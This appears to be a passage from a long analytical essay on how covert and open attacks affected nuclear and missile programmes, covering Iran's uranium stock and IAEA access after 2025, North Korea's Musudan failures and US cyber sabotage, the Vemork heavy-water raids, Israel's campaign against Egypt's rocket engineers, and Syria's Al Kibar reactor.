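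Iran has some reason to suspect that inspections could help guide weapons, since a report on which underground halls had survived would help anyone planning another raid. But Iran would also want to keep inspectors out if it were hiding something. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), the four countries cite the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents access.

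### The uranium and the unvisited plant

When the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a stock it had been building since April 2021. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the IAEA estimated the rest from earlier operating records. The agency believes the stock could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. It aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by the end of November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months.

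Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance, and the IAEA asked to take an inventory. Iran answered that the tunnels had come under illegal attack. Infobae reports that in March the IAEA estimated that just over 200 kilograms of this uranium were still at Isfahan and that there was more at Natanz. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check either estimate.

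The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* adds that, as the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and promised to explain them later. Iran may therefore have moved some uranium, and perhaps spare centrifuges, before the strikes.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its inspection obligations. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel attacked. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive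 Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and describes the tunnels as heavily damaged.

The plant cannot be a response to the open attacks, because Iran declared it before they began. It might be a response to the earlier sabotage, or to the fear of air strikes that had already led Iran to build Fordow, but Iran has released nothing that shows when it decided to build the plant.

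### Why nobody has seen Iran rebuild

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities. AP's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) presented this as a fact about Iran's actions. Grossi described only what the agency had identified, and he warned that satellite monitoring could not replace access.

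His statement covers only the damaged facilities. Iran would have little reason to rebuild those, since its enemies know where they are. It could instead work in Pickaxe Mountain, which American bombers did not strike in June 2025. Iraq's secret work after 1981 also took place away from the ruins of Osirak.

A hidden plant could also be small. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of separative work if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Starting from 60 percent uranium, it takes about 2.2 units if the waste is left at 20 percent. With its existing stock, Iran could therefore make weapons-grade uranium as quickly as it could from natural uranium with little more than 1 percent of the capacity. Instead of replacing 22,000 centrifuges, it could install a few hundred in a building that a satellite would not recognise.

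There are at least three explanations for the lack of visible rebuilding. The bombing may have suppressed the programme, by destroying what Iran needed to continue or persuading its leaders to stop. Iran may be waiting until the threat passes. Or it may be working somewhere out of sight. The evidence that would distinguish them is mostly evidence that inspectors would have to collect:

| Evidence | If force suppressed the programme | If Iran is waiting | If the work is hidden |
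|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the 60 percent uranium | Buried, damaged or given up | Intact and accounted for | Some of it missing |
| Wipe samples at Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain | No trace of new enrichment | No trace of new enrichment | Traces that Iran's declarations do not explain |
| Centrifuges and parts | Few left, no new purchases | Machines in storage, workshops maintained | Machines running, or missing from the count |
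| Conduct once the threat lifts | Little activity | Open rebuilding | A sudden advance, or continued refusal to admit inspectors |

The American account supports the first explanation, though not consistently. NDTV (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote in 2026 testimony to Congress that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Her testimony deserves some weight because American intelligence agencies have more evidence than commercial satellite pictures. It supported Trump's boast about the first strikes but undercut his claim that he had to start a second war to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has offered other reasons for that war, including Iran's growing force of missiles and drones.

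Israel's claim that Iran moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain supports the third explanation. If the claim is true, Gabbard and Grossi could still be right that nobody was repairing the bombed plants. But Israel has an interest in justifying further strikes.

Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful and that it built underground to protect its sites. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out sending any enriched uranium abroad, and that Tehran rejected a Russian offer to take it. The government says it needs the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

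This refusal counts against the idea that bombing has ended Iran's nuclear ambitions, because a government that had given up would have strong reason to trade the uranium for peace. It is equally consistent with Iran waiting and with Iran working in secret. The IAEA says it cannot rule out diversion, meaning that Iran may have taken declared material for some undeclared use, but it has not found that Iran did so.

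On present evidence, the attacks have almost certainly stopped enrichment at the three bombed plants, but nobody has shown that they stopped it elsewhere. Iran seems most likely to be waiting, since it has kept its uranium, stayed in the treaty and made inspections conditional on the end of the war. It could also do some hidden work while it waits, and the first sign of that might come years later, as it did in Iraq.

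### Compared with April 2021

| | After the covert attack of April 2021 | After the open attacks of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of response | 60 percent enrichment announced in two days and running within a week | Law suspending cooperation eight days after the strikes ended; no technical advance seen in 17 months |
| Visibility | Iran announced the advance and inspectors verified it | Iran announces its refusals; satellites show traffic but no repairs |
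| Enrichment | Higher level, lower total output | No sign of enrichment in October 2025; no verification |
| Inspection | Visits to Natanz and Fordow continued; workshop monitoring shrank | No access to bombed sites; only Bushehr since February 2026 |

The third row is based on AP's *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025), in which Grossi also described renewed movement at the sites. Iran may have responded to covert sabotage with a fast, visible advance and to open force with a halt and secrecy mainly because it was in a different position each time, so the table alone doesn't establish that the type of attack caused the difference.

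In April 2021 Iran still had a working pilot plant and needed only to rearrange a few cascades to start enriching to 60 percent. The pilot plant was among the targets in June 2025, and Iran was left with no declared enrichment plant that it was known to be able to run. Because Iran had already reached 60 percent, the next obvious step was weapons-grade uranium, and announcing that would have been far more dangerous than the 2021 announcement.

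Iran's reactions to diplomatic pressure changed too. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran answered an IAEA board resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent uranium. A year later it answered another resolution by ending the Cairo agreement. Iran had already cut monitoring in response to censure in 2022, but after the bombing, access was one of the few things it could still withhold or offer in return for concessions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* recounts that Western governments dropped a planned rebuke in September 2021 after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring. The Cairo agreement, by contrast, did not prevent sanctions.

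The continuing threat of attack matters at least as much as the damage already done. For four years after the June 2021 attack on Karaj, Iran faced no open attack on its nuclear sites and could run its cascades in full view. Anything it rebuilt openly in 2026 would be a target. Trump said in November that the war was "effectively over" militarily, but NDTV reported that he was also weighing renewed strikes.

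If Iran is only waiting, the net delay grows for as long as the threat lasts, and the attackers have to keep up the threat to prolong the delay. An estimate that counted only broken centrifuges would miss this added delay. The whole delay should not be credited to the June 2025 bombing either, because the second war and the strikes that followed it may have prevented repairs that Iran would otherwise have begun.

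Israel also killed senior nuclear scientists in June 2025. Iran had lost Fakhrizadeh five months before the power failure of April 2021, but it was still able to start 60 percent enrichment within days of the failure. Losing several experienced people at once might slow a programme for years, especially in work they had never written down. Analysts could not measure that delay from satellite pictures or an inventory of uranium. Other people have made the decisions since Khamenei's death, which may partly explain any difference between Iran's conduct in 2021 and in late 2026.

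## North Korea's missile failures, 2016 and 2017

North Korea's failed missiles exploded or fell into the sea, leaving outsiders very little to examine, whereas inspectors in Iran could count the centrifuges that had stopped. In 2016, seven of eight tests of one new missile failed while the United States was reportedly trying to sabotage the launches. In 2017, North Korea used a different engine and flew its first missiles able to reach the American mainland. Nobody outside the country can say whether sabotage contributed to the failures or the change of engine, and North Korea's own engineers may not have known.

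### An attack that never got in

The United States reportedly also tried to attack North Korea's nuclear programme at about the time that Stuxnet was breaking centrifuges in Iran. In a Reuters report, *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (The Star, 2015), an American intelligence source described a related virus that would activate on machines with Korean-language settings. A former senior official said that American agents could not reach the computers that ran the weapons programme because the country was too secretive and its networks too isolated. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab said that software related to Stuxnet had infected a computer in North Korea in early 2010. The infection supports the claim that somebody tried an attack, but it does not show that the nuclear programme was the target.

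North Korea was a hard target before anyone attacked it. Its people needed police permission to own a computer, and the country had one main internet connection, through China. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, thought Stuxnet could have worked against North Korea's centrifuges, but said "you still need to get it in." Even a successful attack might have achieved little. Former officials and inspectors believed North Korea probably had at least one nuclear site besides the known complex at Yongbyon, and probably had plutonium, which it could make without centrifuges.

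### Sabotage "left of launch"

David Sanger and William Broad made the missile campaign public in March 2017 in The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017). They reported that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korean missile tests. American interceptor rockets had failed in 56 percent of their flight tests, and Obama wanted another way to stop a missile. The Pentagon called the approach "left of launch" because the attacks come before or during liftoff. The administration before Obama's had already planted defective parts in North Korea's supply chain.

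Sanger and Broad's main evidence that the strikes worked was that many missiles began to fail soon after Obama's order. Supporters of the programme told them it had delayed a North Korean threat to American cities by several years, while other experts blamed the failures on bad manufacturing and incompetence. The newspaper withheld operational details after talks with American officials, so readers could not connect the programme to any particular failure.

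A later New York Times article, republished as Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, reported that even inside the agencies running the operation it was nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused a given failure. In his book *The Perfect Weapon*, Sanger writes that officials asked after each failure, "Was this because of us?" The journalist Bob Woodward wrote that the attacks' "success rate was mixed", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed* (2018). That suggests somebody in Washington believed sabotage had caused some of the failures, but the quotation does not show how they could tell.

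### The Musudan's record

The Musudan, which North Korea calls the Hwasong-10, was the missile that failed most often. It was small enough to move by truck and hide in tunnels, and North Korea wanted it to reach the American base on Guam. North Korea displayed it in a parade in 2010 but probably did not fly it until April 2016. The table follows CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)*, except for the October dates.

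| Date in 2016 | Missiles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 1 | Failed at launch |
| 27 and 28 April | 2 | Both failed at launch |
| 30 May | 1 | Exploded shortly after launch |
| 21 June | 2 | One broke up after 150 km; the other flew 400 km and rose above 1,000 km |
| 15 October | 1 | Exploded after take-off; type disputed |
| 20 October | 1 | Exploded after take-off; type disputed |

*CSIS gives 9 and 19 October for the last two launches. The dates here are those of the US Strategic Command.*

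The widely quoted 88 percent failure rate for the Musudan represents seven failures in eight launches. It includes the two October launches, which the American and South Korean militaries took to be Musudans. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile analyst at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, doubted this. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *N. Korea's failed missile tests could have involved KN-08*, he pointed to satellite images of burn scars much bigger than those left by earlier Musudan tests. Without the October launches, the Musudan failed five times out of six, a rate of 83 percent.

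### The case for ordinary failure

Months before the American programme became public, John Schilling, an expert on North Korean rockets, had explained the early failures without invoking sabotage. In 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016), he noted that the Musudan was a modified copy of the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s. North Korea had lengthened the fuel tanks by two or three metres, and any original Soviet parts would have been at least 40 years old. A copy of a proven design can still fail, because the copyists use different materials and read the blueprints differently. Schilling had seen rocket engines fail only because their maker had moved production from England to Ireland.

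The testing schedule made matters worse. North Korea had usually waited several months to a year after a failure, but it tried the Musudan a second time less than two weeks after the first attempt. Schilling compared this with the American Vanguard rocket of the late 1950s, which engineers launched about once a month under political pressure, with one success in six attempts. In June, North Korea launched one missile only hours after another had broken up. Schilling told The Korea Times (2016) that these "can't be real tests in the engineering sense". The schedule may have followed political dates, since the first Musudan launch fell on the birthday of the country's founder, Kim Il Sung.

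A computer simulation in 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016) found that the Musudan, a lengthened copy of the R-27, was less stable than the original and performed worse. With a realistic warhead, its range was about 2,100 kilometres, more than 1,200 short of Guam. Its single successful flight had probably carried almost no payload. Wertz and Lewis, in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (2013, updated by Lewis in 2024), add that the engine sits inside the fuel tank. This unusual arrangement saved space in Soviet submarines but probably contributed to the Musudan's failures.

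In *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, Lewis (2017) made the broadest case against the sabotage story. He counted 66 North Korean launches since 2014, 51 of which succeeded. Of the 15 failures, 12 involved four new systems, while the older Scud and Nodong missiles worked well. He also argued that Iran and North Korea cooperate so closely on missiles that an attacker could hardly hack one country's without hacking the other's, yet Iranian missiles were not crashing.

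The overall success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The American programme aimed to stop missiles that could threaten the United States, so the attackers had little reason to use their methods on Scuds. One would expect both sabotage and ordinary failures in new systems. The argument from Iran also assumes that anyone who gained access to a design shared by Iran and North Korea would attack both countries' missiles.

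Sanger and Broad made a better point in reply to the sceptics: North Korea had built reliable missiles for decades, so its failures should have become rarer with experience. But that experience was mostly with Scuds and their larger relatives, which burn different fuel in a simpler engine. How suspicious the Musudan's record looks therefore depends on how often such a missile would fail anyway:

| Assumed failure rate without sabotage | Chance of at least seven failures in eight |
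|---|---|
| 10% | Less than one in a million |
| 50% | About 3.5% |
| 80% | About 50% |

The New York Times put the normal failure rate for development flights at 5 to 10 percent. Lewis cited the Redstone, an American rocket that became famous for its reliability after nine of its first ten launches failed. The calculation also treats each launch as independent. If the engineers did not have time to fix a fault, the next missile probably had it too, so eight launches may have amounted to only three or four independent tests. Sabotage is possible, but it is not needed to explain the Musudan's record.

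### A different engine

Kim Jong Un ordered a halt to Musudan tests in October 2016, according to a New York Times article republished by WRAL as *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*. A month earlier, his engineers had ground-tested a different engine, a variant of the Soviet RD-250. They tested it again on 18 March 2017, in what Kim called the "March 18 revolution".

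The Hwasong-12, the missile built around the new engine, also failed at first. According to The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines* (2017), flight attempts began weeks after the March test and first succeeded in May. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, calculated from that steep flight that the missile could travel 4,000 to 4,500 kilometres, far enough to reach Guam. In *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*, he estimated the range of the two-stage Hwasong-14 at about 7,000 kilometres from its first test on 4 July and 9,000 from its second on 28 July, both above the 5,500-kilometre threshold for an intercontinental missile. In November the Hwasong-15 showed a range of about 13,000 kilometres, enough to reach anywhere in the United States.

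American intelligence agencies had told the new Trump administration at the start of 2017 that North Korea was about four years from being able to do this. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence denied that the tests had surprised the agencies. If officials did expect the missile in 2020 or later, North Korea was about three years early.

### Did the failures cause the change?

North Korea was working on a better engine before the Musudan first flew, which counts against the explanation that American sabotage made the Musudan fail and so pushed Kim towards that engine. Wertz and Lewis list the evidence. In July 2011 Ukraine arrested two North Koreans seeking secrets from Yuzhnoye, the design bureau that Wertz and Lewis link to the RD-250. In 2015 the press reported that North Korea had developed a version of the engine. In January 2016 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iranian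 technicians who had gone to North Korea to work on an "80-ton rocket booster", the same description that North Korea gave its new engine that September.

Elleman disagreed about when the work began. He thought North Korea had probably bought finished engines from Russia or Ukraine within the previous two years, perhaps starting its search in 2016 because the Musudan was failing. As evidence, he noted that in March and April 2016 Kim was still inspecting a planned intercontinental missile with a pair of Musudan engines. The two accounts are compatible if North Korea was developing both engines at once, as American officials came to believe. The Treasury published its notice three months before the first Musudan launch, which is hard to reconcile with a search that began after the failures.

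The timing also suggests that North Korea did not develop the new engine in response to the Musudan failures. The engine's first known ground test came five months after the first failure, which is far too short a time to develop an engine but might be long enough to buy one. An American official quoted by Wertz and Lewis said North Korea could make the engines itself. The October halt to Musudan tests is easier to connect with the failures, since seven failures would be reason enough to stop.

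Earlier sabotage might still have encouraged North Korea to develop a second engine, since defective parts were planted before the arrests in Ukraine and Obama's order came before the 2015 reports. But there is no testimony from inside the programme that sabotage influenced the decision.

Other changes explain the speed of North Korea's progress in 2017 at least as well. Kim had made nuclear weapons as high a priority as the economy, and Brookings' *North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Programs* (2018) concludes that by 2016 he had decided to "double down". American officials also believed that they had underestimated North Korea's computer modelling and the help it received from former Soviet specialists. At most, sabotage probably ended the Musudan programme some months early, and it cannot explain why North Korea had a replacement.

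### The search for a culprit

In late October 2016, NK News' *Kim Jong Un to investigate espionage linked to failed missile launch* (2016) reported a claim that Kim suspected American and South Korean intelligence of causing the Musudan failures and would order an inquiry into imported computer chips. The claim came from North Korea Intellectuals Solidarity, a group of defectors in Seoul, which cited one unnamed source. In International Business Times' *North Korea Missile Test*, the group's director said that a team of 60 under the minister of state security would start work on 1 November, and that people involved in the launches had lost their phones and the right to travel.

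Sanger and Broad wrote that the investigation was "widely reported", but many reports relying on one anonymous source add no evidence. They also mentioned that Kim had recently executed senior security officials, without establishing a connection. Still, the suspicion is plausible. Sanger writes that Kim and his scientists knew what had happened to Iran's nuclear programme and had tried to protect themselves from a similar attack. If so, North Korea hardened its programme in response to the sabotage of Iran's.

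Kim had ordered the halt in Musudan tests before the inquiry team was due to start, so the inquiry did not cause it. The inquiry may have slowed the work by frightening engineers and keeping them from travelling, but the programme flew its first successful Hwasong-12 within seven months. The New York Times reported that North Korea had become better at defending itself against cyberattacks, but did not say what the country had changed.

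### Solid fuel

On 12 February 2017 North Korea launched the Pukguksong-2, a land-based, solid-fuel missile. 38 North's *A Paradigm Shift in North Korea's Ballistic Missile Development?* (2017) noted that the launch followed the Musudan's failures. A solid-fuel missile burns a rubbery charge and doesn't need the pumps that feed a liquid-fuel engine, so it has fewer parts that can fail or that a saboteur can tamper with. By April 2017 some solid-fuel designs had a better record than the Musudan.

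North Korea had another reason to choose solid fuel, which is better suited to submarines. According to the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea's March Towards ICBM Capability*, engineers had already replaced a submarine missile's liquid engine with a solid one, which they tested at sea in April 2016. The first Musudan launch was that same month, so the Musudan's failures cannot have prompted the redesign. The submarine missile's 500-kilometre flight in August may have encouraged the government to build a land-based version. North Korea kept developing solid-fuel missiles and tested an intercontinental one, the Hwasong-18, in 2023.

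### Failure without an enemy

North Korea's engineers had reason to respond to the failures whether or not they suspected sabotage. They tested more often, and then their leader stopped work on the missile and backed another engine. Schilling warned in June that they would learn little from launching again so soon, but by October he had partly changed his mind. In 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016), he wrote that the aggressive schedule made each test more likely to fail but that the engineers would learn more.

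In the game-theoretic model of hidden sabotage described earlier, a government that sees enough bad results gives up its project. Kim gave up the Musudan but kept his goal, because he had another way to reach it. Sabotage that looks like bad engineering may therefore persuade the target to abandon a design, but how much that helps the saboteur depends on how good the design was. The Musudan's design was poor, and Wertz and Lewis think its submerged engine also severely hampered North Korea's plan to use two such engines in an intercontinental missile. If sabotage hastened the end of that plan, it may have saved North Korea time.

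The failures may also have misled the Americans. According to WRAL, Washington's sense of urgency faded as North Korea's tests failed in public. Some former Obama officials conceded that underestimating the country's progress had reduced the pressure to strengthen missile defences, enforce sanctions or consider more covert action.

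## Programmes that did not speed up: German heavy water, Egyptian rockets, Syria's reactor

Iraq after 1981, Iran after 2021 and North Korea in 2017 all advanced after somebody damaged, or may have damaged, their programmes. Writers on sabotage return to such cases because the results were dramatic, but a list of only the programmes that sped up cannot show how often sabotage has that effect. If saboteurs struck ten programmes, and three sped up while seven slowed down or stopped, a historian who studied only the three would find acceleration every time, although the true rate was 30 percent. Even the true rate would mean little unless we also knew how often programmes speed up without sabotage.

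Germany's wartime uranium research, Egypt's rocket programme of the 1960s and Syria's secret reactor all came under attack, and none is known to have sped up afterwards.

### Heavy water at Vemork

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split uranium-235 more readily. German physicists settled on heavy water, whose hydrogen is mostly the heavier isotope deuterium, after measurements in 1941 made graphite look unsuitable. The only large source was a hydroelectric plant at Vemork in Norway, where the company Norsk Hydro made heavy water as a by-product of fertiliser production. Germany had controlled the plant since the 1940 invasion and had already raised its output several times over.

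British commandos set out for Vemork in November 1942, but their gliders crashed and 41 men died before any of them reached it. German officers found a marked map in the wreckage and strengthened the guard. On the night of 27 February 1943, a small party of Norwegian soldiers trained in Britain got in and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. They left a British submachine gun behind so that the Germans would blame soldiers and spare the local people. Vemork is an imperfect example of covert sabotage because the raiders hid their approach but wanted the Germans to know which side had attacked.

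The Germans repaired the plant within a few months and added more guards, mines and floodlights. The Allies judged a second raid too difficult and turned to bombers, as Israel later did in Iraq in 1981. In November 1943 American aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on Vemork. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, estimates that this set production back by a few months. Germany then tried to ship the heavy water and related equipment home. On 20 February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the shipment across Lake Tinn, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegians.

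Germany repaired the heavy water plant, hardened it and finally tried to move the work, but it never made a larger effort to catch up, because it had no schedule for building a bomb when the saboteurs struck. The German army had given up control of uranium research in 1942. That June, eight months before the raid, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, left a meeting with the physicist Werner Heisenberg believing that a bomb could not affect the war. Speer continued to fund modest reactor research.

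German chemists studied how to produce heavy water at home, but the government never completed a plant. This also suggests that the government did not badly want a reactor, since otherwise it would probably have built a second source after the first raid on its only supplier, if not before.

The attacks may still have prevented Germany from building a working reactor. Heisenberg's last experiment, early in 1945, came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but needed more uranium and heavy water. Kurt Diebner, who had led a rival group, later blamed the failure mainly on the loss of the Norwegian supply. He had a reason to prefer that explanation to blaming the physicists' own mistakes, though the shortage in 1945 was real. Even with a reactor, Germany would have been years from a bomb.

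### The campaign against Egypt's rocket engineers

Egypt publicly tested rockets in July 1962, and President Nasser boasted that they could reach any target south of Beirut. German engineers, some of whom had worked on Nazi Germany's rockets, were building them at Factory 333. Nasser wanted Egypt to build its own rockets because buying them from the West or the Soviet Union would have compromised his policy of non-alignment.

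The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began Operation Damocles that August. In September Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the project, disappeared. In November a parcel bomb badly injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, one of the leading engineers, and another bomb killed five Egyptians at the factory. The following February a gunman failed to kill a guidance specialist in West Germany. Other engineers received threatening letters. Egypt tightened security around the German engineers and continued the project.

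The campaign collapsed because of a scandal. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two agents who had threatened an engineer's daughter to make her father come home. One of them, the Austrian Otto Joklik, had been involved with the project and claimed that Egypt meant to load the rockets with radioactive waste. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, who valued West German support, demanded the resignation of the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel, and the violence largely stopped.

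Israel then relied more on diplomacy. West German politicians debated a law against working on foreign weapons, but the government preferred to help the engineers find well-paid jobs at home. By some accounts the engineers had left Egypt by the end of 1963, but by others leading figures worked there until about 1965.

The date they left helps explain why they left. If most of them left during 1963, fear is a plausible motive, since the bombs were recent. If the leading men stayed for two more years, they had evidently learned to live with the danger, and the job offers explain their departure better. The later date seems to me more likely for the senior engineers, whose names recur in reports of the programme after Harel's fall.

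Fear and money probably both led the engineers to leave Egypt. The letters and bombs made staying less attractive, but the engineers also needed somewhere to go, and former Nazi rocket specialists had few openings in West Germany in the early 1960s. The scandal may have helped by embarrassing the government in Bonn into making the job offers. If so, Harel's campaign achieved more by being exposed, which he had not planned, than by frightening the engineers.

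Egypt also had problems of its own. Its engineers never produced a reliable guidance system, its army was fighting an expensive war in Yemen, and the Soviet Union was willing to sell it other weapons. Nasser could not respond to the campaign by speeding up, because he depended on foreign experts who could resign. Iraq, by contrast, had its own physicists, including Jafar, to put to work after 1981.

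### Al Kibar

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building that housed an unfinished reactor at Al Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American officials later described the reactor as gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, like North Korea's at Yongbyon, and said North Korea had helped build it.

Syria guarded its nuclear communications long before the programme was attacked. *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (Al Majalla, 2026) recounts that Mohammed Suleiman, the aide to President Bashar al-Assad who oversaw the project, distrusted electronic communications and sent his messages in sealed envelopes by motorcycle courier. The secrecy failed in March 2007, when, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and copied the files on his computer.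 Israeli military intelligence thought the reactor was about two months from starting up.

Air strikes are normally open attacks, but Israel did not admit its 2007 strike on Syria's reactor until 2018. Jewish News' *Israel confirms it carried out strikes on 'Syrian nuclear reactor' site* reports that the briefing before the mission forbade attributing it to Israel, to reduce the risk of war. CTech's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* reports that Israeli officials expected Assad to prefer a cover-up, because otherwise he would have to explain an undeclared reactor to the IAEA and admit a humiliation.

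They judged him correctly. Syria at first complained only that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace. On 1 October, Assad told the BBC that they had hit an "unused military building", according to Hersh's *What Did Israel Bomb in Syria*. He reserved the right to retaliate but did not do so. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, had been sure that Assad would go to war if the United States bombed the reactor, and Ynetnews quotes him conceding that his analysts were wrong. That concession goes a little beyond the evidence, since nobody knows how Assad would have responded to an American strike.

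Because Israel did not publicly claim the attack, Assad could tell Syrians that nothing important had happened. But once he had denied that the reactor existed, he could hardly rebuild it openly or cite its loss as grounds for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran's enrichment plant was public, so Iran could present its move to 60 percent enrichment in 2021 as a response to sabotage.

American officials ended the secrecy in April 2008, when they publicly described the reactor. Assad still denied that Syria had built one and still did not retaliate. Israel's role was by then apparent but still unacknowledged, a distinction drawn by Cormac and Aldrich that may partly explain his restraint. But he had other reasons too, since Israel's air force was far stronger than his and the two countries were holding indirect talks through Turkey in 2008.

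Those talks also shaped Syria's reaction to a second attack. On 1 August 2008 an Israeli sniper shot Suleiman dead at a resort on the Syrian coast. American diplomats in Damascus thought the government might be reluctant to accuse Israel while the talks continued, and reported that Syria's leaders disagreed about whether to break them off. Israel did not formally acknowledge the killing until September 2026, according to Al Majalla.

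An attacker can use silence this way only against a target that has something to hide. For this reason, The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* objected in 2012 to applying the lesson to Iran, whose nuclear programme was already widely known.

### What Syria kept

After the raid Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep evidence from the IAEA. Inspectors who sampled the site in 2008 found uranium particles. Othman attributed them to Israeli munitions, but the agency found that their chemical composition did not fit. Syria then obstructed the investigation, and in 2011 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations. So for years outsiders could not tell whether Syria had given up or was working somewhere else.

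Inspectors learned more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In July 2026, the new government notified the IAEA of an undeclared site (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and the agency concluded that Syria had made the fuel itself (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). They also saw a large store of graphite (Axios, 2026, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*). Syria had intended another site partly for reprocessing, the chemical step that separates plutonium from spent fuel, according to the Associated Press (2026, *U.N. report finds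 Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*).

The bombing destroyed the reactor but left much of the rest of the programme intact. Syria still had uranium, graphite and the means of making fuel, all hidden, yet nobody has found a second reactor. This is stronger evidence that Syria stopped than outsiders had before 2026, when they could have supposed that it had nothing left to work with.

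The evidence that the 2007 raid ended Syria's programme is not conclusive. The IAEA has not said when Syria made the fuel rods, and if they were made after the raid, some of the programme survived. Syria more likely made them earlier, because the reactor was two months from starting up and needed its first load of fuel, about 50 tonnes for a reactor of the Yongbyon type. American officials also said in 2008 that North Korean help had continued after the strike, though that help could as easily have been salvage as construction. Al Majalla notes that nobody has recovered the programme's technical records.

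Other evidence suggests that little happened. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two further locations in August 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the sites that survived the strike as mostly inactive. In September the IAEA's board accepted that Syria had answered all its questions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

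Syria's inaction is easiest to explain after 2011, when the government was fighting a civil war. Between 2007 and 2011 it lost a reactor that it could not easily replace without North Korea, and then the official who ran the project, while American intelligence agencies watched for a second attempt. Israel's silence about the strike made it easier for Assad not to retaliate, but these losses probably did more to keep him from rebuilding.

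### Counting the attacks

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann have tried to count all attacks on nuclear facilities rather than rely on well-known examples. In a pair of studies, they examined why states attack these facilities and what the attacks achieve. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied both studies to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps listed every occasion between 1941 and 2000 when a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made this more likely. The likelihood rose if the two states had been in violent conflict before, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states in the way earlier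 writers had supposed.

Fuhrmann's own survey of the cases seems to conflict with that last finding. He writes that American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that India refrained from attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly for fear of condemnation. The statistical study counts both planned and actual strikes, so the two accounts could both be true if such concerns seldom stop a government from planning a strike but sometimes stop it from carrying one out.

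The second study, *Attacking the Atom*, covers the effects. Its summary, which Carpenter and Grufman (2011) quote from in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, supports neither the sceptics nor the advocates of force.

There are too few cases to support a firmer conclusion. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, but they hit only the German, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian programmes. Iraq's was attacked in 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993 and 1998. Repeated attacks on one programme are not independent tests, because each response depends on the same government, scientists and money.

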